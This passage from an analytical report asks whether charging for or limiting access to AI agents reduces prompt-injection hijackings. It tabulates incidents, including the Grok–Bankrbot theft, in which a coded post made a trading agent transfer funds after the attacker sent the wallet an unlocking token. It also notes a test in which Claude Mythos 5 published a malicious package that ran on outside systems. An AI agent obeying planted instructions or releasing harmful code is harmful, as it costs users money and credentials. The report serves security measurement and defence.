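The clearest financial loss came in May 2026, when an attacker took funds from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The attacker got Grok to post a coded message that Bankrbot, a trading agent, treated as an order to transfer the funds. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written entry, puts the amount taken at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, told users it has recovered about 80%, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

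An access restriction inside the product did not prevent that theft. The wallet could not use the transfer tools until it held a certain digital token, so the attacker sent it one. Similarly, if an account needs a paid upgrade before its agent can do anything dangerous, an attacker may buy the upgrade for the victim.

| Incident | Who could use the product | Reach | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
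| Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 | Anyone, free | Nearly 1 million installations in total | None, because the code failed |
| Cline, February 2026 | Anyone, open source | About 4,000 downloads of the altered version | Unwanted software, but no user data |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Anyone, public package | Nearly 47,000 downloads | No figure |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Anyone on X could write to Grok | One wallet | $150,000–200,000, about 80% returned |
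| Package malware, May–June 2026 | Anyone, public packages | Over 170 packages in the first wave | Credentials from two OpenAI devices; no overall figure |
| Malicious skills, July 2026 | Users of agents that accept skills | Over 1.7 million installations | Keys and credentials, number unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Its cloud customers | One user's report | None known |

Download counts overstate the number of people affected, since automated systems also download packages and one person may do so several times.

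A subscription fee would have done little to prevent these attacks. Changing Amazon Q's code didn't require an Amazon Q account, and the package malware could affect a paying Claude Code customer as easily as someone using a free tool. A different kind of openness mattered in the Cline case, because strangers could write to a page that a powerful agent read. Cline could have kept its code public and its product free while preventing that agent from running commands. It has since removed the agent.

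### Before and after access widened

Three products changed their terms enough to serve as rough natural experiments. Comet went from $200 a month to free on 2 October 2025. Cognition cut Devin's entry price from $500 a month to $20 and later added a free plan. Claude in Chrome was limited to 1,000 users in August 2025 and was available on every paid plan by December. If restrictions prevent hijackings, the number of hijackings per user should have risen after each change.

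The figures needed to check this are missing for Comet, Devin and Claude in Chrome. PPC Land details Comet's flaws before and after the price change but gives no number of users attacked in either period. Anthropic's published results for Claude in Chrome cover tests, not successful attacks on customers. None of the seven confirmed incidents above involved these products, but so short a list cannot show that their users escaped harm.

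Counting published flaws in Comet could misleadingly suggest that free access led to more of them. Brave published its first finding in August 2025, while the browser still cost $200. LayerX's link attack and Brave's faint-text attack became public in October, after Comet became free. But according to PPC Land, LayerX reported its attack to Perplexity on 27 and 28 August, and Brave reported its second on 1 October, so all three flaws were discovered before Comet became free.

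The web scans can't show whether attacks increased after Comet became free either, because neither has a figure from before then. Khodayari's scan was a single snapshot from October 2025, and Google measured its 32% rise from November. Even a clear jump that autumn could have had other causes, since OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October and Anthropic was admitting more users to its agent. Anthropic also published improved safeguards on the day it opened Claude in Chrome to all Max subscribers, so a fall in hijackings per user could have hidden any harm from wider access.

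Real attacks may have been too rare in 2025 for the changes to have a visible effect. Suppose each user's agent read 1,000 random web pages a month. Khodayari and colleagues found ten pages that sought data, so even if all ten came from the 1.2 billion addresses in the archive, a pilot with 1,000 users would have had less than a 1% chance of encountering one in a month. A million users would have encountered about eight, and roughly one attack would have worked at the 11.2% success rate from the start of Anthropic's pilot. Agents don't read pages at random, and email attacks would add to the total, but on these numbers almost no attacks would have succeeded either before or after the change.

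### Why incident counts mislead

Popular products attract more attackers, as the earlier break-even calculations would suggest, and most of these products are easy to get. Raw counts of recorded attacks therefore tend to make widely available products look worse than restricted ones.

Security advisories have the same problem and also depend on what a developer chooses to publish. Help Net Security reports that among the agent projects the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) tracks, the workflow tool n8n had the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22.

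Products also differ in what they let an agent do. Grok could lose money because it had a wallet. Since developers tend to charge for the most powerful features, attacks on a paid agent might do more harm per user than attacks on a free one because the paid agent can do more, rather than because it is paid.

The best-documented incidents left traces that anyone could examine. Package registries keep old versions and download counts, and a public ledger records cryptocurrency transfers. If a hosted agent forwards someone's private email to a thief, the evidence is in the developer's logs and perhaps the victim's outbox, so outsiders learn of the attack only if the developer or the victim discloses it. This makes open-source projects look worse than hosted products even when attackers hit both equally often.

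Press reports, however, inflate the count by describing researchers' demonstrations as attacks. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) refers to "four July attacks", but research teams carried out all four. Choi and colleagues, discussed earlier, similarly tested their methods on real products and reported the flaws to the developers. Headlines can also exaggerate real incidents. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a security blog's headline about Cline that treats 4,000 downloads as 4,000 compromised machines.

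Incident collections can count one event twice or include events without an attacker. The AI Incident Database groups several press reports of the Grok theft, and a careless reader could count two thefts because one report puts the loss at $150,000 and another at $200,000. Unit 42 and Forcepoint each list a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, possibly the same one. OWASP's roundup for the third quarter of 2026 includes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems. SC Media's account of that case describes no hijacker. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, but limiting who can use a model does not prevent accidents in its developer's own tests.

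Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incident numbers alone. The ranking gave practitioners' votes 75% of the weight and a collection of 6,639 incidents the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

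OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", in which developers work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. This may be right, but the number would also be low if few criminals had tried, or if victims had not noticed. The incident data do not show which explanation is correct. If victims are failing to notice attacks, agents are much less safe than OWASP's explanation implies.

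### Figures that would allow a fair comparison

Developers of hosted agents could settle much of this with data they already hold or could collect. The most useful figure would be successful hijackings per active user per month, before and after a change in access. Developers should also publish how many planted instructions the agents read. Without that count, a rise in hijackings could mean either more attacks or more effective ones.

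Automated detectors miss some attacks, so a developer would also need to check a random sample of sessions by hand, with the users' permission. The sample has to be large because, even if reviewers find no hijackings in 1,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 hijackings per million sessions.

The time from release to first malicious use would help show whether a restriction delays attackers. The unauthorised release of Cline came 58 days after the developers' mistake, but only eight days after Khan's publication. For a closed pilot, developers should measure the delay in total hours of use as well as days, because a small group encounters few attacks.

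Developers could also trace which accounts attackers had used for testing. After confirming a hijacking, a developer could search its logs for earlier sessions in which an agent read a similar text, then record whether the account was free, paid, invited or stolen. Charging for access might stop some attackers if most successful ones had rehearsed on free accounts, but it would make little difference if most had no account. The logs would not include attackers who practised on another company's agent, so developers would have to compare records.

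Perplexity has a good opportunity to test whether restricting access reduces hijackings, because it put Comet's browser control behind paid credits in September 2026 after almost a year of free access. It could compare hijackings per active user before and after that change, then do the same for the same months at a company that didn't change its prices. This would help separate the effect of access from general trends.
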